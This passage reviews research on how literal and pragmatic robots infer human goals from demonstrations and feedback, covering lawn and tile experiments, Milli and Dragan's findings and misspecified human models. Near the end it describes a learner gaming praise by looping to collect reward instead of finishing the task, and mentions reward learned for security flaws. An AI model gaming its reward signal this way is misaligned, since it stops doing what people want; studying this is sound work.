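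The share also depends on what the robot does with its beliefs. Suppose that after watching the person, the robot decides whether to take a shortcut across the grass. The shortcut gives a reward of 1 if the grass is fine to walk on and −c if it is off limits, and the pavement gives 0. A pragmatic robot takes the shortcut only if it saw the person on the grass. A literal robot that saw the person on the pavement still believes there is a one in three chance that the grass is fine, so its expected reward from the shortcut is 1/3 − 2c/3. If c is below 1/2, this is positive, and the robot crosses the grass whatever the person did.

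In that case, the literal robot earns (1 − c)/2 with either kind of human. The pragmatic robot earns 1/2 with a pedagogic human and 1/4 with a literal one. So C is 1/4 − c/2, G is c/2, and the break-even share is 1 − 2c. If the penalty for trespassing is small, say c = 0.1, the pragmatic robot is worth building only if more than 80% of people teach. At c = 0.4, the share only has to exceed 20%. If c is above 1/2, both robots keep off the grass after seeing the person on the pavement, so it makes no difference which one the designer builds.

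Extreme penalties for overconfidence instead favor the literal robot. Under a logarithmic loss, a robot that gives the truth a probability of zero incurs an infinite loss, and the pragmatic robot does this whenever a literal human takes the pavement past a usable lawn. The literal robot then does better unless every person teaches. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the pedagogic human never makes mistakes. A pragmatic robot that allowed for even rare mistakes would never be completely certain, so its loss would be finite.

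### When the robot starts from the wrong prior

The literal robot is a best response to the literal human only on average over the reward functions the person might have, and only if the robot's prior matches how often each one occurs. For a single reward function, the pragmatic robot can do better with a literal human. When the grass is off limits, for example, the pragmatic robot loses nothing with a literal human, while the literal robot loses 1/9 with either human.

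If the prior is wrong, the same thing can happen to the average. Suppose nine lawns in ten are off limits, but both robots still start at 50%. The literal robot loses 0.1 with a pedagogic human and about 0.12 with a literal one. The pragmatic robot loses only 0.05 with a literal human, because its false assumption that the person is teaching pushes it towards "off limits" and so corrects for the false prior. In this example, the pragmatic robot does better than the literal robot even with literal humans once more than 5/7 of lawns are off limits. Above 9/11, the pragmatic robot with a literal human also does better than the literal robot with a pedagogic human.

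Correcting the prior restores the ranking. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a formula for the literal robot's belief. Suppose a person who makes no mistakes has k equally good actions under one goal and m under the only alternative. If the robot sees an action that is among the best for both goals, its belief in the first goal moves from b to

mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

For "off limits", k is 1 and m is 2, so a robot that starts at 50% reaches 2/3, as before. A robot that correctly starts at 90% reaches about 95%. With a literal human, its average loss is 0.047, just below the pragmatic robot's 0.05.

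The two players may also start from different priors, a case that *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* examines as a test of stability. A teacher who cannot observe the learner's beliefs may be wrong about its prior. This does no harm in the grass example, because walking across the grass convinces the robot whatever its prior. In tasks where the best demonstration depends on what the learner already believes, the teacher may choose an unhelpful one, and teaching may stop being an improving response.

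### When teaching makes things worse

The middle inequality fails if people teach in a way that a literal robot misreads. A person might warn the robot off the grass by putting a foot on it, then pulling back and shaking their head. A literal robot that registers only the foot on the grass becomes certain that the grass is fine. If the same person walks across grass that is fine, the robot is right about every usable lawn and completely wrong about every forbidden one. Its average loss is 1/2, twice what the pragmatic robot loses with a literal human. Praise and punishment can mislead a robot in much the same way if it treats them as payoffs instead of comments.

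Teaching can also do harm without any misunderstanding, if it is less informative than what the person would have done anyway. Suppose someone is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and a robot watches what they take from the cupboard. A literal human takes the right tin 90% of the time and a cup the other 10%. The robot knows which drink they want if it sees the tin and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly if it sees the cup, so it is right 95% of the time overall.

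Now suppose a pedagogic human teaches by the usual formula with α = 1, choosing each item with probability proportional to the literal robot's resulting belief in the truth. The tin produces a belief of 1 and the cup a belief of 1/2, so this person takes the tin two thirds of the time and the cup one third. The literal robot's accuracy drops to 83%. A pragmatic robot draws the same conclusions from the tin and the cup as a literal one, so it is right 95% of the time with a literal human. The pedagogic human and literal robot now do worse than the literal human and pragmatic robot, reversing the earlier order, even though the teacher uses a standard formula and the robot's prior is correct.

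The teacher in this example isn't trying hard enough to teach. A higher α makes the person favor the tin more strongly, but at α = 3 they still take the cup 11% of the time, slightly more often than the literal human does. The teaching becomes an improving response only when α is above about 3.2, so the ranking depends on how hard people try to teach as well as on whether they try.

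## People showing other people which tiles are safe

The ranking of the four pairs assumes that a literal learner does no worse when a person tries to teach it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues studied how real people teach, and Milli and Dragan later tested robots on the demonstrations from that study.

In the first experiment, participants crossed a grid with three possible goals, and some had to show a partner which goal was correct. When one way of entering the goal was more revealing than another, participants who were showing the goal chose it an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal (F(1,57) = 16.17, p < .001).

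The second experiment used colored tiles. A player moves one tile at a time until they reach a yellow tile, which is worth 10 points. White tiles are worth 0 points. Orange, purple and cyan are each either a safe color, also worth 0 points, or a dangerous one, where every step onto a tile loses the player 2 points, so there are eight possible reward functions.

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and excluded two because of missing data. After some practice, 29 people joined a "Do" group and 29 a "Show" group. Everyone played one round with each reward function, and the researchers told them each time which colors were safe. The Do group played for points, worth two cents each. The Show group earned points in the same way, but the researchers also told them that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. The watcher's points would count towards the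 demonstrator's bonus, which gave the Show group much the same incentive as the human in an assistance game.

### Detours, lingering and loops

The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group made detours through several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colors met.

| Average | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colors visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
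| Share of visits on colored tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant (p < .01). The two groups won about the same number of points, since extra steps over safe tiles carried no penalty. The experiment therefore shows how people teach when teaching barely lowers their score.

Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which finds the numerical value for each color that best explains the route. Although the algorithm is literal, it came closer to the true values after watching the Show group than after watching the Do group. The paper plots this gap without stating its size or testing its significance, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The direction is what matters for the theorem, and in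 this task real teachers improved a literal learner's inference.

### Planning around the observer's beliefs

The 2016 model of showing picks whole routes by how convincing they are, and only considers routes up to a fixed length. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with a demonstrator who plans each step with both the grid and the observer's beliefs in mind.

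The observer in this plan is naive, which here means the same as literal. It starts with a probability of 1/8 for each reward function and updates after every step. The demonstrator receives the task reward plus the teaching bonus that Milli and Dragan later adopted for their pedagogic human:

r(s, a, s′) + κ [b′(r) − b(r)]

Here the action a takes the player from position s to s′, and b and b′ are the observer's beliefs before and after the step.

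The demonstrator's situation now includes the observer's belief as well as a position on the grid, which lets the model account for loops. When the demonstrator returns to a tile, the observer's belief has changed, so a different move may be best.

This model limits how much a player can gain from teaching. Without discounting, the gains in the observer's belief along a route add up to the total rise, which can't be more than 7/8 when the observer starts at 1/8. Discounting also makes later rewards worth less. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), a longer study published in a psychology journal in 2021, reports simulations with κ at 10 and a discount of 5% per step. With those settings, a player who is one step from the goal loses just under one point by going away and coming back, so the loop is worthwhile if it raises the observer's belief by about a tenth.

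Whether visiting a safe tile repeatedly teaches an observer more than visiting it once depends on how many mistakes the observer expects. In the 2018 simulations, the naive observer assumed that the player chose with a temperature of 3. At that temperature, a player choosing between two tiles that are identical except for a 2-point penalty on one steps on the penalized tile 34% of the time. If the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that orange is safe, seeing the player choose orange over white once raises that to only 60%. Seeing it three times raises it to 76%, so the player has a reason to visit orange repeatedly.

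A sophisticated observer, the counterpart of a pragmatic robot, runs this model of the demonstrator backwards. Moves on the tile grid always succeed, so its belief B changes by

B′(r) ∝ P(a | s, b, r) B(r)

where P is the probability that a showing demonstrator takes action a. The observer has to keep track of two beliefs, its own and the naive observer's belief b, because the demonstrator chooses actions for their effect on b.

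In the 2018 simulations, the sophisticated observer gave more probability to the right answer than the naive one did. However, the simulated player who was only doing the task had a temperature of 0.08 and would almost never step on a dangerous tile, while the naive observer expected the much noisier player described above. The naive observer therefore learned too little from ordinary behavior, and was not the best response to a literal human that the theorem requires. *Communication in Action* fixes this by giving the literal observer an accurate model of the simulated player.

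The belief-planning model also fits what people did. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues fitted it to each participant and compared it with a model of someone who only wants points. The belief-planning model has three extra parameters, which would be expected to add about 3 to the measure of fit by chance. The improvement was 3.5 for a typical member of the Do group and averaged 13.5 for the Show group. The fitted weight on teaching averaged 5.3 in the Show group and 2.6 in the Do group.

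### Telling observers what to expect

The 58 demonstrators played eight rounds each, which produced 464 demonstrations. In the 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed each demonstration to four new participants, who each watched only one, for a total of 1,856 observers. Two of the four read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colors were safe. The other two read nothing about teaching.

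Every observer judged whether each of the three colors was safe and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They gained five cents for a right answer and lost five for a wrong one. Crossing the two factors gave the same four pairings as in the theorem, with people in place of robots.

Both factors made correct judgments more likely. In a logistic regression, a demonstration from the Show group raised the log-odds by 0.40 (p < .001), and the instruction to expect teaching raised them by 0.13 (p < .05). Ho and colleagues report that accuracy increased by 1.5 and 1.14 times, but these figures are odds ratios. If observers were right 75% of the time, for example, multiplying their odds of 3 to 1 by 1.5 would raise their accuracy to about 82%.

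The table applies both coefficients to an assumed starting accuracy of 75%:

| Demonstration | Observer told nothing | Observer told to expect teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Doing | 75% | 77% |
| Showing | 82% | 84% |

The demonstrator's behavior therefore had about three times as large an effect, in log-odds, as the observer's expectations. The reward function mattered more than either. Its effect had a standard deviation of 0.92, so some combinations of safe and dangerous colors were much harder to convey than others, whoever was demonstrating.

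### No visible penalty for expecting a lesson

If people behaved like the robots in the theorem, the instruction to expect teaching would help with the Show group's demonstrations and either make no difference or do harm with the Do group's. The regression would then show an interaction between the instruction and the type of demonstration. Adding an interaction term did not improve the fit in 2018, and *Communication in Action*, which reanalyzes the same observers, estimates the interaction at 0.09 (p = .52). People who wrongly expected a lesson were not detectably worse at judging the tiles than people who did not expect one.

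The data can't rule out a small penalty. The published coefficients imply that the instruction raised the log-odds by about 0.085 for observers of ordinary demonstrations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.11 to 0.28. From a baseline of 75%, that means anything from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of five. In Malik and colleagues' cooking simulations, a pragmatic robot lost 7 points through its mistake with noisy humans. A loss that large looks unlikely here, although the tasks are very different.

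The reason people did so well is less clear. The control group can't be treated as literal observers, because nobody told them that their partner was not teaching, and they could have suspected teaching when they saw someone walk in circles on the purple tiles. The instruction may also have made people watch more closely, which would help with any demonstration and could hide the harm from reading too much into an ordinary one. Telling some observers that the player did not know anyone was watching would separate these explanations better.

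The instruction also raised people's confidence by 3.6 points out of 100, again with no significant interaction. For observers of ordinary demonstrations, the coefficients imply a rise of about 3 points. So, like a pragmatic robot, people drew firmer conclusions when they wrongly believed that someone was teaching them, but the effect was small.

### Jumping over red tiles

The journal version's sample for the colored-tile task is no larger, but it adds a second task with 80 new demonstrators. In this task, the lesson is about how the world works. The player earns 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carry the player two tiles forward instead of one. Strong jumpers do this three quarters of the time, and weak ones do it one quarter of the time. The 41 people in the Show group would win or lose 50 points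 depending on whether a partner could tell if the jumpers were strong or weak.

A player who tries to jump over a red tile to show others whether it is safe loses an average of 2.5 points if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak. Even a failed attempt is therefore a sign that the player believes the jumpers are strong. An observer who only counted successful and failed jumps would miss this, and a single failure would lower the observer's belief that the jumpers are strong from 50% to 25%.

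Ho and colleagues simulated demonstrators who planned for each kind of observer. Both kinds of demonstrator jumped more than someone playing only for points, but only those who expected the observer to consider their intentions took more risky jumps. People in the Show group behaved like these demonstrators. They made 0.71 more jumps per round than the Do group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. They assumed that the learner would consider what they were trying to do. A literal robot can do this because it also infers the goals behind actions.

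Another 320 people then watched these demonstrations, with or without the instruction to expect teaching. Showing helped again, with a coefficient of 0.90, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5, though the paper gives 2.31. The instruction had no effect this time on accuracy (−0.01, p = .90) or confidence, and there was still no interaction. Ho and colleagues suggest that with two possibilities instead of eight, the demonstrations left little room for interpretation. The benefit of expecting a lesson, already small on the colored tiles, disappeared in the second task. The harm did not appear either, but the evidence for its absence is weaker, because the same calculation from the coefficients allows a loss of up to about seven percentage points.

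### When the same action means more

Expectations can matter much more when a learner sees only one ambiguous action. *Communication in Action* re-analyzes an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult, while tidying up, put a block called a "blicket" on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult did this seemingly by accident, on purpose but without comment, or after telling the child, "Look, watch this." The researchers then gave the children other blickets, none of them magnetic.

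Four-year-olds who had heard the announcement explored these blickets for longer and tried more times to pick up paperclips than those in the other two groups, which did not detectably differ from each other. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. In the model of Ho and colleagues, a literal observer treats the detour to the paperclips as noise because it doesn't help with the tidying. A pragmatic observer sees a reason for it and becomes more confident that blickets in general are magnetic. The children's firmer conclusion was wrong about the blocks in front of them, and they spent longer trying to make those blocks work.

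A learner who isn't told whether someone is teaching has to judge from that person's behavior. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that began unsure whether the demonstrator meant to inform it, and updated that belief along with its belief about the task. On the colored tiles, its final belief in the true reward function was 0.23 higher after demonstrations from the Show group than after those from the Do group. Its belief that the person was teaching was only 0.09 higher, so people's routes gave it only a modest clue that they were teaching. The difference in that belief was 0.17 on the jumper grids, where people took risks in order to teach.

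## Robots interpreting the same tile demonstrations

People who watched strangers cross the colored tiles did no measurably worse when they wrongly thought they were being taught. Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations from the same experiment to a literal and a pragmatic robot. As their theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot with people who were teaching.

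### Naming one of eight reward functions

Both robots update their beliefs about the eight reward functions after every move, like the literal and pragmatic observers that Ho and colleagues modeled on the same grid. Milli and Dragan measure how often the function that a robot ends up finding most probable is the right one. Random guessing would score 12.5%. Assigning the right function a probability of 30% and each of the other seven 10% counts as much as assigning the right one 99%.

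Milli and Dragan tested all four pairs of human and robot twice. They first used the routes that real people took in the Do and Show groups, and then routes that they simulated from the robots' own models of people. With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot beat the literal one, as expected. With real people, the top two pairs changed places:

| Pair | Place in the theorem | Place with real people |
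|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | 1 | 2 |
| Literal robot, pedagogic human | 2 | 1 |
| Literal robot, literal human | 3 | 3 |
| Pragmatic robot, literal human | 4 | 4 |

The difference between the two mismatched pairs was statistically significant and in the direction the theorem predicts, but the difference between the top two pairs was not significant. Milli and Dragan show the accuracies with real people in a bar chart, without giving the numbers.

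They point out that this order is a stronger argument for the literal robot than the theorem is, because the literal robot did better with both groups. But its lead in the Show group could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that the pragmatic robot's advantage, which was clear in simulation, disappeared with real teachers. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that the pragmatic robot is the best response to the person teaching it, and this robot was the best response only to a simulated person.

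The experiment used one small grid and fewer than 60 people, and each person's routes are not independent of one another. The model settings came from Ho and colleagues, who chose them in 2018 to make simulated routes look broadly like human ones. They used very different temperatures for a simulated player who was only doing the task and the player that an observer imagines. Milli and Dragan write a single temperature for both and do not give its value. A different value would change how much the robots learn from each step, and could change which robot does better.

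### A different score and a different winner

In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues also simulated a literal and a pragmatic observer of the routes taken by the Do and Show groups. They report results similar to those of their human observers, who were slightly more accurate after reading that their partner was trying to teach them. So expecting to be taught seems to have helped a little in their simulation, though it did not help in Milli and Dragan's.

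The two studies differed in their settings and in how they scored the observers. Ho and colleagues measured the average probability that an observer gave to the truth about each color. As the lawn example showed, an overconfident observer can do better on this kind of score. Suppose two robots each watch ten demonstrations. The first always ranks the right reward function highest and gives it a probability of 50%. The second gives its favorite 95% every time, but its favorite is wrong twice. The first robot wins ten to eight on Milli and Dragan's count of correct favorites, but the second wins on average probability, with at least 76% against 50%.

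Counting right answers avoids that problem. A squared or logarithmic score on the same routes would be a better guide to which robot to trust with a decision, but neither study reports one.

### Teachers who sometimes just play

Since the pragmatic robot did well with simulated teachers, its trouble with real teachers must come from some difference between the two. Milli and Dragan hypothesize that people in the Show group were sometimes literal. In the theorem's ranking, the pragmatic robot has both the best and the worst result, with the literal robot's two results in between. The pragmatic robot's performance therefore drops more when a supposed teacher isn't teaching.

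To test the hypothesis, they first checked which of the two models fitted each participant better. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the Do group, or 26 of 29 people. The pedagogic model fitted better for 70.0% of the Show group, which is not a whole number of people out of 29 but would be 21 out of 30. With either sample size, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50% to 83%.

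Milli and Dragan then simulated a Show group in which only 70% of demonstrations came from the pedagogic model and the rest from the literal one. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. If the pragmatic robot is right almost every time with simulated teachers and 90% of the time overall, it must be right about two thirds of the time with simulated literal people.

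In their second test, each person mixes the two kinds of behavior from one move to the next:

P(a) = α P_pedagogic(a) + (1 − α) P_literal(a)

Here α is the probability that a given move comes from the pedagogic model. The best-fitting α for the whole Show group was 0.5. Even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either model alone.

One possible reason for the better fit is that each pure model assigns almost no probability to some moves. Suppose someone makes a move that has a one-in-a-million chance under the pedagogic model and a 50% chance under the literal model. Mixing 1% of the literal model into the pedagogic model raises the chance to about one in 200, which is 5,000 times higher, and lowers the probability of any other move by at most 1% of its original value. Mixing in a little of almost any second model would help in this way, so the better fit is only weak evidence that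 people were switching between teaching and playing.

The pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time when Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which everyone had an α of 0.5. Its accuracy fell to 90% when they gave each simulated person the α that best fitted one real participant. This change again did not affect the literal robot.

The individual values of α fell roughly into two clusters, which makes the population harder for the pragmatic robot than its average suggests. Suppose a route has four moves at which a teacher would move differently from an ordinary player. A person who has a 50% chance of teaching at each of these moves makes at least one informative move 94% of the time. If half of people always teach and the other half never do, the average is the same, but half of the routes contain no teaching.

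Ho and colleagues found similar variety when they measured how much adding a teaching motive to a model improved its fit to each person's moves. In the Show group, the standard deviation of this improvement was about two thirds of its average, so some people looked much more like teachers than others. However, Milli and Dragan estimated each person's α from at most eight short rounds. Estimates from so little data vary more than the true values do, so the fall from 97% to 90% may overstate how much individual differences matter.

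### Why mixed teaching explains only part of the gap

In simulation, the pragmatic robot, at 90%, still did better than the literal robot, but with real people it did only as well or slightly worse. Partly literal teachers can therefore explain about ten points of the pragmatic robot's lost accuracy, but not why it no longer did better than the literal robot.

A break-even share can be calculated here too, as in the lawn example. Suppose, for illustration, that the literal robot is right 80% of the time with everyone, while the pragmatic robot is right every time with teachers and two thirds of the time with everyone else. The pragmatic robot then does better if more than 40% of people teach. The estimated share of teachers in the Show group is well above that, and so is the bottom of its confidence interval. If the models were otherwise correct, the pragmatic robot should have done better.

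Milli and Dragan conclude that real people must also differ from the model in ways the study did not identify, and that the literal robot is more robust to these unknown differences. They consider this a stronger reason to choose the literal robot than its tolerance of changes in α, since the pragmatic robot stayed accurate over a wide range of α in simulation. But their evidence is indirect. They inferred the unknown differences after one explanation fell short, and they tested only one task and one pedagogic model. Another pedagogic model might fail less, and in another task the unknown differences might reduce the literal robot's accuracy more.

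### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot the mixture as its model of people, but it became no more accurate on the real Show demonstrations, even though the mixture predicts people's moves much better. They describe the idea as estimating how pedagogic each person is, but the results they plot are for a robot that uses the same α for everyone. If people fall into two clusters, a shared α of 0.5 describes few of them well. A robot that infers which kind of person it is watching might therefore still be more accurate. A mixture did help a learner in a different task, where the aim was to find a hidden word.

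More generally, the failure arises because predicting a person's behavior from a known goal is a different problem from inferring the goal from known behavior. Milli and Dragan measure how well a model does each. Its predictive likelihood is the probability it gives to all the observed behavior, given the true goals. Its inferential likelihood is the probability it gives to all the true goals, given the observed behavior, after applying Bayes' rule. They prove, using an example with nine observations, that one model can have a higher predictive likelihood than another but a lower inferential likelihood.

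Their example is abstract, but it can be told with drinks. Some people want coffee and others want tea. A robot sees each person take one thing from the cupboard, which may be the coffee tin, the tea tin or a cup. These are the nine observations:

| What the person wanted | Coffee tin | Cup | Tea tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tea | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In both models, someone who wants coffee takes the coffee tin two thirds of the time and a cup one third of the time, which is correct. In Model 1, someone who wants tea takes the tea tin two thirds of the time and a cup one third of the time, which matches the observations exactly. Model 2 wrongly reverses these two probabilities.

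To find the predictive likelihood, multiply the probabilities of all nine choices. Under model 1, six of the choices have probability 2/3 and three have probability 1/3:

(2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ = 64/19,683

Under model 2, four have probability 2/3 and five have probability 1/3:

(2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ = 16/19,683

Model 1 therefore predicts the behavior four times as well.

For the inferential likelihood, only the three cups matter, because either tin reveals the drink for certain. The robot starts out thinking that coffee and tea are equally likely. Under model 1, both kinds of drinker are equally likely to take a cup, so the robot stays at 1/2 each time it sees one. Its inferential likelihood is

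(1/2)³ = 1/8 = 0.125

Under model 2, a cup suggests tea with probability 2/3 and coffee with probability 1/3. One of the three people with a cup wanted coffee and two wanted tea, which gives

1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

So model 2 is better at inferring what people wanted, although it is worse at predicting what they do. This claim is correct when the exponent in the last formula is 2, but the paper prints it as 3, which would give 8/81, or about 0.099, and reverse the result. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the tile study, repeats the error.

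Model 2 does better here because two mistakes happen to cancel. The robot assumes that the two drinks are equally popular, although six of the nine people wanted tea, and model 2's mistake about tea drinkers pushes the robot towards tea. If the robot starts with the correct prior of 2/3 for tea, model 1 scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 scores 16/125 (0.128), so model 1, the better predictor, also makes the better inferences.

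However, a model can be better at predicting what a person does but worse at inferring their goal, even when the prior is right. Suppose a person crossing a park has one of two equally common goals. They go left around a pond 90% of the time, whatever their goal, and then choose between two paths, taking the one that matches their goal 80% of the time. One model includes the habit of going left but treats the choice of path as random. Another treats the direction around the pond as random but has the right probabilities for the path. The first model predicts better, giving what the person does a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 0.36, against 0.30 for the second. But it can't use the path to infer the goal, so it identifies the goal correctly only half the time, compared with 80% for the second model.

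On the tiles, too, a model could become much more accurate by predicting moves that have little to do with which colors are safe. Steinhardt and Evans had already warned of this problem in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They note that machine learning is good at improving accuracy on observable data but offers much less assurance about a model's hidden quantities. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could fit models for inferential likelihood directly, which is harder because the calculation for each demonstration sums over every candidate reward function.

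### When a better model is guaranteed to help

Although a better model of people can make a robot worse, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives reason to think that improving the model can still be worthwhile. It begins, however, with a worse result than Milli and Dragan's.

Their robot chooses the reward function under which its model gives the observed actions the highest probability. They prove that in any task with continuous actions, a tiny error in the model can make this inference badly wrong. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the robot's model, in every situation and for every reward function, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. They change the person's behavior only in very narrow intervals around the actions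 the robot sees, so the person rarely acts differently from the model.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist. They therefore add a condition on how behavior may depend on the reward, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make that action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most

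(2/c) × KL(person, model)

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between how often the person takes an action and how often the model expects it. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

This bound doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's proof. The bound on the error shrinks as the model improves, but the error can still rise from one model to the next while staying below it. Hong and colleagues write that a better model will steadily improve the inferred reward, but the theorem guarantees this only in the limit, as the divergence approaches zero. The bound can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive another bound, on the divergence for a shortsighted person, who discounts future rewards more than the robot assumes. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount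 factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, this bound is 40. A divergence of 40 would mean that the model typically underestimates the probability of what the person does by a factor of e⁴⁰.

The divergence helps explain why the literal robot's mistake tends to be milder. When the grass is fine in the lawn example, a pedagogic human always walks on it, while the literal robot expects this half the time, so the divergence is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A literal human takes the pavement half the time, but the pragmatic robot gives that zero probability, so the divergence is infinite. Hong and colleagues' theorem concerns reward functions that vary continuously, so it does not apply directly to two kinds of lawn. They do point out, however, that the divergence can be small only if the model allows for everything the person might do. The literal robot's model allows for everything a teacher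 does on the lawn, but the pragmatic robot's model does not allow for a literal human taking the pavement when the grass is fine.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulations, on grids and in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They varied how far a simulated player misjudged the physics and, in other tests, how shortsighted or inexperienced the player was. Smaller errors in the model of the player went with smaller errors in the inferred reward.

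Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed near-perfect play would misjudge where the landing pad was. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation program into the robot's model, its estimate of the pad's location improved.

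Milli and Dragan's mixture gave no such improvement. In Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander test, the imitation program also produced the behavior that the robot had to interpret, so by the end the robot's model was exactly right. On the tiles, Milli and Dragan mixed two theoretical models, and there was no guarantee that any mixture of them would match real people. The Lunar Lander test shows that errors shrink as the robot's model approaches a perfect one, but not that every better-fitting model is a step in that direction. Also, none of the Lunar Lander players was trying to teach.

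### Which mistakes do the most harm

Treating people as noisily rational is not always safe. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with systematic biases and compared a robot that knew the bias with one that always assumed noisy rationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than the biases themselves.

In one of their examples, a person who looks only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. Milli and Dragan's theorem can't be relied on here, because it covers only people who do at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human would, and a shortsighted person may do much worse. The theorem supports using the literal robot when it is unclear whether someone is teaching, but not when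 it is unclear whether they are competent.

The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that overlooks this learns that the shopper likes flashy packaging. At worst, the robot believes that the person chose the worst available option, and so it learns the opposite of what they want. The paper finds that some mistakes about options are much less harmful than others and suggests that designers deliberately err towards the milder kind. Milli and Dragan's advice to prefer the literal robot follows the same principle. Mistakes about options should matter especially to a pragmatic robot, because it draws conclusions from what people could have done but didn't.

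In the simulations of Chan and colleagues, a human error does less harm when the robot has an accurate model of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a person evaluates blocks of computer code and fails to notice that one has a security flaw. In one version, the person's feedback is equally consistent with the true reward function and one that rewards security flaws, so the robot may learn the wrong one. In another, the robot can recover the true reward function from the mistaken feedback because it has an accurate model of what the evaluator believes about each block.

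A wrong estimate of how noisy people are can be harmless. Because β multiplies the reward, doubling one and halving the other leaves behavior unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to show that a robot with the wrong β learns the right reward function at the wrong scale, as long as the rescaled version is among those it considers. But the robots on the tiles choose from eight fixed reward functions, so they cannot change the scale, and a wrong β makes them draw conclusions that are too strong or too weak from each move.

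People may also change while the robot is watching them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even the earlier methods designed for uncertain or imperfect people assume that their behavior follows a fixed rule. It studies how to infer a reward function from someone who is still learning the task. Milli and Dragan's models also assume a fixed rule, although each participant played eight rounds and might have taught better in the later ones.

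The closest parallel to the pragmatic robot's mistake comes from another chapter of Milli's thesis, in which a person can give a simulated robot feedback by correcting its route or by switching it off. The robot can also learn from which type of feedback the person chose. If the person switches it off when they could have corrected it, perhaps every available correction would have taken it through lava. When the person does choose carefully, a robot that assumes this learns more than one that doesn't.

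Milli varied how carefully the simulated person chose the type of feedback and how carefully the robot assumed they chose it, across 50 random reward functions. When the person chose at random, a robot that treated the choice as informative formed badly distorted beliefs and lost more reward. When the person chose with at least moderate care, the robot's beliefs were close to correct even if it misjudged exactly how careful the person was. Milli therefore suggests that robots treat the choice as informative only for people who choose well.

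In this simulation, too, robots that assumed the person's true degree of care sometimes lost more reward than robots that assumed a different one. Milli attributes this to the effect of the person's care on how often each type of feedback occurs. The loss measure may also contribute. It adds up the loss from acting on each candidate reward function, weighted by the robot's belief in that candidate. Like the unsquared score on the lawn, this can favor a robot that is more confident than its evidence justifies.

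## Praise and punishment meant as lessons but taken as payoffs

A literal robot did only slightly worse when it missed a lesson on the lawn or the colored tiles. It can do much worse when the lesson consists of praise and punishment. A person who says "good dog" usually means that the last step was right. A machine built for ordinary reinforcement learning treats the praise as a payoff and tries to collect as much of it as possible, which may not require doing what the person wants.

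*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compares two kinds of learner. A reward-maximizing learner chooses the actions that will bring it the most reward over time. An action-signaling learner treats feedback as evidence of which actions the teacher considers correct, and performs those actions.

### A lap through the garden

In their task, a virtual dog walks on a grid of nine tiles. A path runs from the bottom left corner up the side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are garden. Participants had to teach the dog to reach the house by the path. After each step, they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through "Bad dog" (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and "Good dog" (+0.5) to treats (+1).

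Suppose a teacher praises every correct step, including a step out of the garden, scolds every wrong one, and gives treats when the dog enters the house. The dog is on the last path tile, next to the house. It can go in, which earns 1 and ends the day, or it can walk in a circle:

| Step | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Down into the garden | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Left, back onto the path | +0.5 | 0 |
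| Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, to the tile where it began | +0.5 | 1.0 |

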